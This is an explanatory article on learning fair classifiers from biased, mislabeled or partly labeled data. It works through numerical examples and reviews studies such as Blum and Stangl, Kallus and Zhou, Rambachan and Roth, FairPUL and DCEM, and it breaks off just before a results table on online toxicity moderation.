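A hypothetical employer has 600 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group have strong applications and half have weak ones. In both groups, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones are qualified, so the most accurate classifier accepts only the strong applicants. Biased assessors have recorded 40% of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, at the same rate for strong and weak applications.

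| | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 300 strong | 240 | 240 | 60 |
| Group A, 300 weak | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Group B, 100 strong | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| Group B, 100 weak | 20 | 12 | 88 |

Among group B's strong applicants, 48 are recorded as positive and 52 as negative. Accepting all of them produces 52 errors against the recorded labels, and rejecting all of them produces 48. An algorithm that minimizes these errors therefore rejects everyone in group B, including the 80 strong applicants who are qualified.

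| Classifier | Recorded errors | True errors | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | 184 | 160 | 80% and 80% |
| Accept strong applicants in A, nobody in B | 180 | 220 | 80% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 360 | 400 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 440 | 400 | 100% and 100% |

Equal opportunity excludes the classifier in the second row. The best classifier in the first row satisfies it, because random mislabeling does not change the measured true positive rate. To reject all of group B under this constraint, the algorithm would also have to reject all of group A, whose labels are correct, and recorded errors would rise to 360.

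The example also shows why enforcing fairness can seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. The constraint lowers accuracy from 77.5% to 77% on the recorded labels but raises it from 72.5% to 80% on the true labels. A developer who compares the two classifiers' accuracy on the employer's records would choose the one that is less accurate on the true labels. *ABCFair* compared methods and found the same reversal in data on school performance.

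Many other classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity, and the proof rules them out in two steps. Suppose a classifier rejects 10 strong applicants in group B and accepts 40 weak ones. On average, 4.8 of the 10 and 4.8 of the 40 are recorded as positive, so reversing both decisions leaves the recorded true positive rate unchanged and removes 30 recorded errors. After all such swaps, the only alternatives left are classifiers that are too strict or too lenient by the same degree in both groups. As that degree increases, recorded errors change linearly, from 184 for the best classifier to 360 for rejecting everyone or 440 for accepting everyone. The best classifier therefore has the fewest recorded errors whenever it has fewer than both of these extremes.

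To state this as a condition, let r be group B's share of the population, η the share of the best classifier's decisions that are wrong, and ν the share of group B's positives recorded as negative. If nobody is missing from the data, the best classifier beats rejecting everyone when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

and it beats accepting everyone when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η) − η(1 − 2ν)] > 0

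In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4, so the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64 and both conditions hold. There are 400 strong and 400 weak applicants, so rejecting everyone makes 0.44 × 400 = 176 extra errors and accepting everyone makes 0.64 × 400 = 256. The full theorem also covers data from which some of group B's positives or negatives are missing altogether.

The first condition fails if group B is large and its labels are very poor. If group B made up half the population and assessors mislabeled 90% of its positives, the left-hand side would be −0.12, and the constrained algorithm would reject everyone in both groups. If assessors in the example mislabel fewer than 37.5% of group B's positives, the constraint is unnecessary. Recorded positives still outnumber recorded negatives among the group's strong applicants, so an algorithm with enough data finds the best classifier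 without the constraint. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

### Equalized odds, demographic parity and reweighting

Equalized odds excludes the best classifier here because the classifier's false positive rates seem unequal. It accepts 60 of the 300 recorded negatives in group A (20%) and 52 of the 140 in group B (37%), but 32 of those 52 people are qualified applicants with a wrong label.

In this example, the algorithm can satisfy equalized odds with the fewest recorded errors by treating group A worse. It accepts 69 weak applicants from group A and rejects 17 strong ones, which raises the group's false positive rate to 37% and leaves its true positive rate at 80%. Group B gets the right decisions, but accuracy in group A falls from 80% to 71%, even though every label in that group is correct.

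Whether demographic parity recovers the best classifier depends on the kind of bias. Blum and Stangl conclude that it fails under both mislabeling and under-representation, but their worked example removes people from the data. If 40% of group B's positives disappeared from the employer's files, 68 of the group's remaining 160 applicants would be strong. The best classifier would accept 42.5% of group B and 50% of group A, which violates demographic parity. If assessors only mislabel people, nobody disappears, and the best classifier accepts 50% of each group. Demographic parity then recovers it under the same two conditions as equal opportunity, provided the two groups have equal shares of strong applicants.

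Another remedy is to give group B's recorded positives more weight, so that their share matches the share of positives in group A. In the example, the weight is 140/60, or 2.33. The 48 recorded positives among strong applicants then count as 112, against 52 negatives, so the algorithm accepts strong applicants. The 12 among weak applicants count as 28, against 88 negatives, so it rejects weak ones.

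Reweighting can fail if negatives are missing too. Suppose group B has 30 positives and 90 negatives, and the features separate them perfectly. If two thirds of the negatives disappear and assessors mislabel half the positives, the data contain 15 recorded positives among 60 people. This rate of 25% matches the true base rate, so the weights don't change. But half of the 30 qualified applicants are now recorded as negatives, so accepting all 30 produces as many errors on the recorded labels as rejecting them. Equal opportunity still works in this case if the theorem's conditions hold.

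### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Blum and Stangl assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, so the groups' base rates are equal. They argue that this is plausible in some settings, such as when groups commit an offence at similar rates but police arrest one group more often.

If only 50 of group B's 200 applicants are strong and everything else is as before, the best classifier finds 40 of the group's 70 qualified applicants, or 57%, compared with 80% in group A. It therefore violates equal opportunity even on correct labels. To satisfy the constraint with the fewest recorded errors, the algorithm keeps the best decisions for group B and rejects 86 of the 300 strong applicants in group A, lowering that group's rate to 57%. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticized this kind of levelling down. Without the constraint, the algorithm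 would have rejected all of group B and made 190 true errors. With it, the classifier makes 211. The constraint helps 40 qualified people in group B and harms 69 in group A.

Unequal noise causes a similar problem. If the application form predicts job performance less well in group B, so that 70% of that group's strong applicants and 30% of its weak ones are qualified, the best classifier has a true positive rate of 70% in group B and 80% in group A. Requiring equal true positive rates would again rule out the classifier that this constraint is supposed to recover.

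The theorem also requires that a positive's chance of being mislabeled not depend on their features. Suppose assessors overlook 40% of qualified people with strong applications but 80% of those with weak ones. Recorded positives in group B are then 48 strong applicants and 4 weak ones, so the best classifier's measured true positive rate for the group is 48/52, or 92%. To bring it down to group A's 80%, the algorithm rejects 13 of the 100 strong applicants. The measured rates then match, but group B's true rate is only 69%. The constraint still does more good than harm, because without it the algorithm would reject everyone in group B, but it leaves an 11-point gap in the true rates that no test on the same records can detect.

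### When the record also contains false positives

Wang and colleagues found that constraints can do harm when labels are wrong in both directions. Take two groups that are alike in every respect, with half of each truly positive. Group A's labels are correct. In group B, 30% of positives are recorded as negative and 30% of negatives as positive, so only 70% of the recorded positives are real. A classifier that ignores group and has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups will have a measured true positive rate in group B of

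0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

The measured gap is 18 points, although the true gap is zero. Because the classifier applies one rule to both groups, it can close this gap only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, and it then can't distinguish positives from negatives. Wang and colleagues prove this for any level of this two-way noise.

The result is consistent with Blum and Stangl's. In their model every recorded positive is real, so the false gap does not arise, and the algorithm can also use a separate rule for each group. Which result applies depends on whether the recorded positives are real.

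Wang and colleagues tested their result on census income data by flipping 30% of women's labels in each direction and leaving men's labels unchanged. They trained two classifiers on these labels, one with a constraint on true positive rates and one without. The reported rates imply that a positive label here means a low income.

| | No constraint | Equal true positive rates required |
|---|---|---|
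| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constrained classifier nearly equalized the true positive rates by classifying almost everyone as positive. Accuracy fell more for men, whose labels were correct, than for women. The constraint could cause some of this loss even with clean labels, because income patterns differ between women and men. But overall accuracy was about 78%, compared with 83.8% for a classifier that the researchers trained on clean labels with the stricter equalized odds constraint.

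They also give a formula for the unfairness that remains after training with equalized odds on noisy labels. The formula is less reliable for missing positives, because its derivation assumes that the classifier's decision is independent of the true label once the recorded label is known. This assumption fails in the employer's data, where the best classifier accepts 80% of the qualified people in group B who are recorded as unqualified, but 20% of those who really are unqualified.

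If the error rates are known, developers can correct both the error count and the constraint. The first of the two methods that Wang and colleagues propose changes the penalty for each mistake so that, on average, it equals the penalty under true labels. When the only errors are positives recorded as negatives, at rate ν, the corrected penalties are:

- for a recorded positive: 1/(1 − ν) if the classifier rejects the person, and −ν/(1 − ν) if it accepts them
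- for a recorded negative: 1 if the classifier accepts the person, and 0 if it rejects them

In the employer's group B, accepting all the strong applicants gives a loss of 48 × (−0.4/0.6) + 52 = 20, and rejecting them gives a loss of 48/0.6 = 80. These losses equal the true numbers of errors. But the employer would need to know that ν is 0.4, which it can't learn from the records alone.

In tests with heavy noise, where 10% to 55% of labels were wrong depending on the group and the true label, the correction usually helped. On the income data, enforcing equalized odds without the correction left a gap of 8.4 points and an accuracy of 76.1%. The correction reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy to 81.2%. When the researchers estimated the error rates instead of supplying the true ones, the gap was 1.4 points, but accuracy was no better than without the correction. On a German credit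 dataset with only 1,000 records, the correction increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points. The second method, which needs only the sum of each group's two error rates, reduced the gap in both datasets.

### How standard fairness methods cope

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, examined ready-made fairness methods. They used Blum and Stangl's bias model to corrupt training data from four public datasets and one synthetic dataset, then tested the resulting classifiers on data without added bias. They mislabeled between 0% and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative. In a separate set of experiments, they removed up to 90% of the group's positives and up to 90% of its negatives, in 100 combinations. They repeated each experiment five times.

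Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. A plain logistic regression with no fairness method was relatively stable, and often fairer than classifiers designed to be fair. Three methods held up well:

- Reweighing gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated.
- Adaptive reweighing adjusts the weights repeatedly during training until the classifier meets a fairness constraint.
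- Exponentiated gradient trains a series of classifiers with changing penalties for unfairness, then chooses among them at random for each decision.

A version of the third method that selects a single classifier was very unstable, which led the researchers to suggest that randomness might help.

These results fit the theory only in part. Reweighing did well, as Blum and Stangl would predict. But Sharma and colleagues ran the other two methods with equalized odds, which, by the theorem, cannot recover the best classifier from mislabeled data. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can fall short of the best one and still change little as the labels get worse. Wang and colleagues also used the approach behind exponentiated gradient in the income experiment, where the constraint did harm. A method that tolerates missing positive labels may therefore fail when some positive labels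 are also false.

Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reweighing, but it is weak. With unlimited data, the classifier's average loss on the true population is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. Even if the smallest is half as large as the largest, the guarantee allows a loss 128 times the lowest possible. The proof covers people missing from the data, not mislabeled people, so the evidence on label bias comes only from the experiments.

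### When people are missing from the data

A fairness constraint can also fail when labels are selective, meaning that outcomes are known only for some people, such as approved borrowers. Developers can enforce equal opportunity among those people, but they will use the classifier on everyone. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the gap that remains in the full population "residual unfairness".

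Suppose 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan, and 50 of the 100 in each group have high credit scores. In the past, a bank approved all of these high scorers. Of the 50 with low scores in each group, it approved 40 in group A but only 10 in group B.

| Would repay | Past approvals, A | All applicants, A | Past approvals, B | All applicants, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
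| Low score | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

A new classifier accepts everyone with a high score and, in group A, five eighths of those with low scores. Among past borrowers, its true positive rate is 75/90 in group A and 50/60 in group B, or 83% in both. Among all good applicants, it is 81% in group A and 50% in group B. Most past borrowers from group B had high scores, so testing the classifier on them overstates its true positive rate for that group.

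In general, if the true positive rates are equal in the training data,

residual gap = change in group A's true positive rate − change in group B's

where each change is the rate in the full population minus the rate in the training data. Here the changes are about −2 and −33 points, which leaves a gap of 31. Kallus and Zhou describe the cause as an unequal benefit of the doubt. The bank took chances on low-scoring applicants from group A but seldom on those from group B, and a supposedly fair classifier trained on its records repeats the pattern. In their own simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the standard adjustment always set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than it would have with complete data.

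They then used records of New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a classifier to predict who was carrying a weapon and imposed equal opportunity, with innocent people as the positives. To estimate how the classifier would treat the city's residents, they gave more weight to stops of people from racial groups and precincts that the records under-represented. The table shows the share of innocent people whom the classifier would target.

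| | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, city estimate | Equalized odds, stop records | Equalized odds, city estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

The city figures depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble those they didn't stop, including in how suspicious their behavior looked. If police mostly stopped people who stood out, the estimates are too high, though the effect on the differences between groups is unclear.

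A developer who knows the makeup of the full population can use the same weights to correct the constraint, by enforcing equal opportunity on the weighted records. This works only if past selection depended on recorded features and not on anything else related to the outcome.

### When a biased decision-maker makes the model more lenient

Officers and loan managers often see information that isn't in the data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that this can lead a model to treat a group more favorably the more the decision-maker discriminated against it, which the paper calls bias reversal. It requires three conditions: outcomes are known only for people the decision-maker selected, the decision-maker applies a different threshold to one group, and the decision-maker uses information that isn't in the data.

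In the main example, police search pedestrians for contraband. An officer gains 1 from finding contraband, loses c for each search, and gains an extra τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches a Black pedestrian if the estimated chance of finding contraband is at least c − τ, and a white pedestrian if it is at least c.

Take 200 Black pedestrians who look identical in the data. Officers can see that 100 of them are behaving suspiciously. These have a 30% chance of carrying contraband, and the others have a 10% chance. Officers with a threshold of 20% search only the first 100. Biased officers with a threshold of 5% search all 200. What a model then predicts for these pedestrians depends on how developers use the records:

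| What the model learns to predict | Unbiased officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, with unsearched people counted as carrying none | 15% | 20% |

In the first row, the biased officers' records lead to a lower prediction because those officers also search less suspicious people, so the model would direct fewer searches at Black pedestrians. In the other two rows, the model inherits the bias, and its predictions rise as the officers become more prejudiced.

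The third row is the usual practice with medical records, where developers treat untested patients as healthy. Suppose the 200 people are patients who look identical in the data. In each group, half have a 30% risk of disease and half have a 10% risk, so the true average is 20%. Doctors test everyone in group A but only the higher-risk half of group B. A model trained on tested patients predicts 20% for group A and 30% for group B. If developers count untested patients as healthy, the model predicts 20% for group A and 15% for group B. If flagged patients receive treatment, the same testing decisions favor group B under the first model and harm it under the second.

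Rambachan and Roth checked their predictions on about 350,000 searches from the New York stop records for 2008 to 2013. For the extra information, they used the officers' stated reasons for each stop, which they hid from the model. They simulated increasingly biased officers by discarding half of the searches each time, so that the Black share of the rest ranged from 80% to 95%. As that share rose, fewer Black people were in the top half of predicted risk when the model was trained on search results alone, but more were when it was trained on either of the other two labels.

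Kallus and Zhou used records from the same program and concluded that bias persists even after a fairness adjustment. The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about the officers. Kallus and Zhou assume that selection depends only on recorded features, so the risk scores are correct and the problem lies in thresholds set on an unrepresentative group. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers also use unrecorded information, which makes the scores themselves wrong. Unlike Kallus and Zhou, they study how predictions change as officers become more biased, and they don't claim that the resulting model is fair.

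Bias reversal also depends on accurate search results. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the labels are biased, which Rambachan and Roth's model rules out. The reversal can also disappear when the classifier can't use race or infer it from other features, because a change in how officers treat Black pedestrians then also alters the predictions for white pedestrians.

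## How can a fair classifier be learned from positive and unlabeled examples?

Developers can estimate each person's chance of being truly positive and then enforce fairness on those estimates instead of on the biased labels. With positive and unlabeled (PU) data, they can get these estimates by training a model f to predict who has a label and dividing its scores by the label frequency c, provided that every true positive is equally likely to have a label.

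### Dividing by the label frequency

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have an abnormal scan. Doctors have recorded 60% of the ill patients, whether or not their scan was abnormal.

| Scan | Patients | Truly ill | Recorded as ill | f | f/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 200 | 160 | 96 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Normal | 800 | 80 | 48 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Four in five of the 200 patients with an abnormal scan are ill, but an uncorrected classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 flags nobody. After the division, it flags all 200.

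The hospital would have to estimate c, because it doesn't know how many patients are ill. A common method is to average f over recorded positives that developers held back from training. If the features show with certainty who is ill, f equals c for every ill patient, so the average is also c. In this hospital the scan is far from conclusive, and the average over the 144 recorded patients is (96 × 0.48 + 48 × 0.06)/144, or 0.34, far below the real 0.6. Dividing f by 0.34 gives patients with an abnormal scan an impossible 141% chance of illness, and dividing the 144 recorded patients by 0.34 gives 424 ill patients instead of 240. With an accurate f, this method can underestimate c but never overestimate it, since no patient's chance of being ill exceeds 100%.

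### How FairPUL works

FairPUL, Wu and He's algorithm, adds fairness to this correction. It adjusts a classifier after training, so it works with any model that gives the probability of a label. Its inputs are the recorded positives, the unlabeled people, a validation set drawn the same way as the training data, and the trained model f. It estimates c by averaging f over the recorded positives in the validation set, then looks for a separate threshold for each group.

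For equal opportunity, the rule is to flag a person if

- in group A: f/c ≥ 1/(2 − λ/π_A)
- in group B: f/c ≥ 1/(2 + λ/π_B)

where π_a is the share of the whole population that is in group a and truly positive. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the same form for the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity. When λ is zero, both thresholds are 0.5. If π_A is 0.2, π_B is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.57 in group A and falls to 0.40 in group B. It moves further in group B because each positive there makes up a larger part of the group's true positive rate.

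To choose λ, FairPUL needs to know the true positive rates, and it estimates them without true labels:

estimated true positive rate = (average of f × Ŷ)/(average of f)

Both averages run over everyone in the group, and Ŷ is 1 for people the classifier flags. The formula replaces each unknown true label with the person's chance of being positive, f/c, and c then cancels. FairPUL tries different values of λ and keeps the one with the smallest estimated gap. It chooses which values to try by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse value to avoid getting stuck. The version for equalized odds searches for two such numbers because it also has to match the false positive rates.

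Wu and He prove that, with unlimited data, the gap shrinks to zero and the error rate approaches that of the best fair classifier. The proof assumes that f divided by the estimated c converges to the true probability, which fails if the estimate of c is as far off as in the hospital. For equal opportunity, the search can still find thresholds that equalize the true positive rates, because the estimates of those rates don't contain c. But if the estimate of c is too low, the classifier will flag too many people overall.

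### FairPUL on the COMPAS data

Wu and He tested FairPUL on three public datasets, including 5,278 COMPAS records in which a positive is a defendant who reoffended. They hid a random share of the positive labels from the training data. The naive classifier in the table treats every unlabeled person as negative. Both methods start from a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight boundary. The F1 score is 2 × precision × true positive rate/(precision + true positive rate). It is 1 for a perfect classifier and is set to 0 for one that flags nobody.

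| Positives with a label | Naive, F1 | Naive, gap in true positive rates | FairPUL, F1 | FairPUL, gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.604 | 0.219 | 0.650 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.529 | 0.237 | 0.648 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 0.274 | 0.126 | 0.646 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.006 |

When 50% of the positives are labeled, the naive classifier satisfies equal opportunity perfectly because it flags nobody, which Wu and He call "fake" fairness. As in the hospital example, f is c times a probability, so it can't exceed c. Once half of the positives lack a label, an accurate f therefore never rises above the usual threshold of 0.5. The gap is already smaller at 80% than at 90%, but only because the classifier finds fewer positives in both groups.

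Ordinary fairness methods don't solve this problem. At 90% labeling, the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues reduced the naive classifier's gap to 0.034, but its F1 score fell to 0.409.

FairPUL's F1 score of 0.648 is hardly better than a program would get by flagging every defendant. Since 47% of the defendants in these data are positive, such a program would have a precision of 47%, a true positive rate of 100% and an F1 score of 0.64, with no gap between groups. F1 scores and gaps alone can't show whether FairPUL flags nearly everyone, but underestimating c would push it in that direction. An underestimate would also explain why FairPUL beats the naive classifier even at 100% labeling, where there are no missing labels to correct. Wu and He suggest instead that their estimate of c helps with the imbalance between positives and negatives.

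The results on German credit data are stronger evidence. Flagging everyone would give an F1 score of only 0.46, because 30% of the people are positive. At 90% labeling, FairPUL reached an F1 score of 0.580 with a gap of 0.034, compared with 0.471 and 0.099 for the naive classifier. A standard PU method with no fairness constraint reached 0.574 with a gap of 0.054, so much of the gain came from the PU correction.

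In all these experiments Wu and He treated the benchmark labels as true, although COMPAS labels miss people who reoffended without an arrest. They also hid labels at the same rate in every group. The results therefore don't show how FairPUL performs when labels are biased.

### When each group has its own label frequency

FairPUL uses one c for everyone, but in the imaginary clinic the label frequency was 0.8 in group A, 0.5 in group B and 0.65 overall. Suppose f takes the patient's group into account and predicts correctly who has a diagnosis. Within group a, f is then c_a times the chance of being ill, and FairPUL's estimate of the true positive rate becomes

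(c_a × average of P(Y = 1 | x) × Ŷ)/(c_a × average of P(Y = 1 | x))

Since c_a cancels, the estimate is correct, however poorly doctors diagnose the group. The estimate of the false positive rate has no such luck:

estimated false positive rate = (average of (c − f) × Ŷ)/(c − average of f)

Here c must be the group's own label frequency. For the clinic's classifier, which flags 75 ill and 45 healthy people in group A and 60 of each in group B, the estimates are:

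| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, true and estimated | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate, true | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate, estimated with c = 0.65 | 3.2% | 8.0% |

The estimated gap in false positive rates is almost three times the real one. If the classifier also flagged 75 ill and 45 healthy people in group B, the false positive rate would be 5% in both groups, but the estimates would be 3.2% and 6.8%. The equalized odds version of FairPUL would then change the classifier to close the estimated gap, even though the classifier is already fair.

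The equal opportunity version can do much better. Dividing every score by 0.65 leaves the scores too high in group A and too low in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore flags people in group A whose true risk is at least 41%, but flags people in group B only if theirs is at least 65%. If the true risks have the same distribution in both groups and FairPUL estimates π_a from the same scores, equalizing the true positive rates moves the score thresholds to 0.62 for group A and 0.38 for group B. Both thresholds correspond to a true risk of exactly 50%, so the constraint undoes the label bias, as in Blum and Stangl's theorem.

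All this requires f to use the patient's group. A model that doesn't use it mixes the two label frequencies, so c_a no longer cancels. Labels must also be missing at random within each group. If doctors mainly record severe cases, the formula gives more weight to those cases and overstates the true positive rate, as does a test on the recorded cases.

Estimating c separately in each group can create a false difference between groups, because the usual average falls further below c the less reliably the features identify positives. Suppose doctors record 60% of ill people in each of two groups, and the scan identifies illness perfectly in one group but only as well as in the hospital example in the other. The estimates would be 0.60 and 0.34, although the label frequency is the same in both groups. Using the groups' relative prevalence, the ratio of their base rates, can avoid the need to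 know c.

### Propensity scores

If doctors diagnose severe cases more often than mild ones, a single labeling rate per group is not enough to correct for missing labels. Bekker and colleagues instead use each positive's propensity score e, the chance that it is labeled. They count each labeled positive as 1/e positives and 1 − 1/e negatives, and each unlabeled person as one negative.

If 100 people have a mild form of a disease and doctors have recorded 10 of them, e is 0.1. Each recorded case then counts as 10 positives and minus 9 negatives. The 10 cases together count as 100 positives and minus 90 negatives, and the minus 90 cancels the 90 unrecorded cases that the algorithm counts as healthy. On average, the method therefore gives the same error for a classifier as the true labels would. If developers mistakenly set e to 0.2, the 10 cases count as only 50 positives, half as many as they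 should.

But the propensity score e is as hard to observe as the true label. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) proves that infinitely many combinations of propensity scores and true probabilities can explain the same records. In one of them, every positive has a label and everyone without a label is healthy. An earlier algorithm estimated both together by maximizing the probability of the observed data, so it could fit the data perfectly and still return badly wrong estimates.

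Gerych and colleagues describe two situations in which the propensity score has a unique solution. In "local certainty", the features determine the class completely, as the pixels of an image determine whether it shows a dog. Anyone who could have a label must then be positive, so e equals f. In the "probabilistic gap", the features leave some doubt about the class, but some people are certain to be positive, and e is a linear function of the chance of being positive. Positives who resemble negatives are then less likely to have a label. For example, if e is 0.8 times that chance, a person with a 50% chance of being positive has a propensity score of 0.4 and an f of 0.2. The highest value of f is 0.8, so one can calculate the person's chance from f as the square root of 0.2/0.8, or 50%.

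The second scenario requires that two people with the same risk have the same chance of a label, whatever their group. This is a serious drawback for fairness because it rules out the label bias in the clinic. It also rules out the paper's opening example, in which people with health insurance are more likely to be diagnosed than those without it. Developers could apply the method to each group separately, but each group would then need enough recorded cases and some members whose features leave no doubt. Local certainty allows labeling to differ between groups, but it requires features that determine who is ill, and few medical records contain them.

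Gerych and colleagues report more accurate propensity scores and classifications than earlier methods produced on a range of benchmark datasets. But Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, later tested the probabilistic gap method on eight datasets where its assumption did not hold, and its AUC was identical to a naive classifier's on all eight. This follows from the assumption, because if e rises with the chance of being positive, so does f, and the correction changes people's scores without changing their order.

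Kumagai and colleagues get around the problem by also using a "confidence" that each recorded case is positive. Hospitals and companies often have such figures already, for example from several annotators who judged the same case. The propensity score e equals f divided by the chance of being positive, so it can be calculated for a recorded case from its confidence value. The values needn't be accurate probabilities. In theory, any consistent distortion that preserves the order of the cases still leads to the best ranking. That condition would fail if annotators were less sure about positives from one group than about equally clear positives from another.

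On four image datasets, the method's average AUC was 0.03 to 0.13 higher than the naive classifier's. On two tabular datasets, it was at most 0.01 higher for blood and slightly lower for diabetes. In these tests, the confidence came from a model trained on 10,000 fully labeled cases, which a developer with PU data would not have. Human annotators supplied the confidence instead in tests on two image datasets. On one, the method did no better than it did with every confidence set to 1, and on the other it did only 0.01 better. These results are averages over all cases, so they don't show whether any group gained.

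*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) avoids propensity scores by making a new assumption about how positives get their labels. Combining this assumption with results from robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate some violated assumptions, makes learning simpler. Teisseyre and colleagues show that the assumption is more general than several common ones, and report that their method predicts better and runs faster than existing methods. However, Kumagai and colleagues say the assumption still restricts the form of the propensity score, and warn that methods relying on such assumptions get much worse when the assumptions fail. Better predictions overall also don't guarantee a smaller gap between groups, so a developer would still need a fairness step such as FairPUL's.

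### Learning from biased testing decisions

Unlike PU data, medical records sometimes show which patients doctors tested, so they contain reliable negatives as well as positives. Schubert and colleagues point out that medical researchers have long studied the errors caused by testing only some patients, which they call "verification bias". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* presents DCEM, a method for such records when untested patients are recorded as healthy and doctors test some groups less than others.

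DCEM uses the causal model of Chang and colleagues, which assumes accurate tests and features that include every direct cause of the disease. The algorithm begins by training two models. One predicts disease, using tested patients only, and the other predicts each patient's chance of being tested from their features and group. It then repeats two steps:

1. Tested patients keep their recorded label. Each untested patient gets a "pseudo-label", which is the disease model's current estimate of their risk.
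2. The disease model is retrained on these labels, with an added penalty if its estimate multiplied by the chance of testing conflicts with the record.

The penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, most of all where testing was common. Suppose an untested patient has a pseudo-label of 0.5. If similar patients had a 90% chance of being tested, the estimate that minimizes the loss is about 0.35. If they had a 10% chance, it is 0.49. A model trained on biased records gives undertested patients scores that are too low relative to other patients' scores, and the penalty counteracts this by lowering estimates less where testing was rare. The scores are meant to rank patients well, so hospitals shouldn't read them as exact risks.

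Weighting each tested patient by one over their chance of being tested seems more direct, but a few patients could then determine the result. Doctors often test nearly everyone with certain symptoms and almost nobody without them, and a patient who had a 2% chance of a test would count as 50 people. A lender can reduce this problem by accepting some applicants it would otherwise refuse, as in the simulations of Valdrighi and colleagues, but researchers who work with old hospital records can't order more tests. DCEM avoids the extreme weights, though, like weighting, it can't learn anything about patients who had no chance of a test.

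The researchers first tried DCEM on simulated patients, whose true labels they knew. In the main comparison, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and one group was half as likely to be ill but twice as likely to be tested. The "ROC gap" is the area between the two groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate, so it is zero if the curves coincide. DCEM had a median ROC gap of 0.030, the smallest of the methods compared, and a median AUC of 0.787. A model that treated untested patients as healthy had an AUC of 0.657.

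Training only on tested patients gave a better median AUC, 0.815, but its AUC fell as low as 0.623 as the researchers varied the relation between features and disease. DCEM's never fell below 0.768. When doctors tested the sicker group more, DCEM no longer had a clearly smaller ROC gap than the other methods, because there was less bias to correct. With very little testing, every method had large ROC gaps.

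For a more realistic test, the researchers predicted sepsis from the records of 5,301 Black and White hospital patients. About 90% of the patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers took the recorded diagnoses as true and simulated biased testing decisions to hide some of them. In the setting they highlight, DCEM's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model with all the labels. Three of the eight other methods had a smaller ROC gap than DCEM's 0.105, but one of these ranked patients worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.342. An AUC of 0.62 is low for a screening tool, mostly because of the features, since using all the true labels hardly raised it.

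DCEM would not solve the problem Schubert and colleagues found with electrocardiograms, because it assumes that the model's inputs include everything that affects both testing and disease.

### Moderating posts as they arrive

Online platforms have PU data too, because users report only some toxic posts. New posts arrive constantly, and retraining on all of them each time takes a lot of computation. Jung and Wang (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Online Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, developed a method that updates a classifier with each new batch of posts. In their data from Wikipedia discussions, the two groups are comments with terms about sexuality, of which 36% are toxic, and comments without them, of which 9% are. A classifier that relies too heavily on the terms will flag harmless comments about sexuality.

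Jung and Wang's method builds on a standard way to count false alarms without labeled negatives. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are toxic. A classifier flags 230 posts, including 75% of the toxic posts that users have reported. If the reported posts are typical of toxic posts, the classifier must have caught about 150 of the 200, so the other 80 flags are false alarms. The calculation requires the base rate, here 20%, which Jung and Wang assume developers know.

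They add a penalty for unequal true and false positive rates to this count. A classifier could reduce that penalty by finding fewer toxic posts in both groups, a form of levelling down, so they also penalize any fall in the true positive rate or rise in the false positive rate from one training step to the next. During online learning, another term discourages large changes between batches, so that a few unusual posts don't change the classifier too much.

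The table gives results for one type of neural network, without and with the fairness penalty. The gap combines differences in true and false positive rates. "Chat" is a second toxicity dataset, and "News" is a misinformation dataset.

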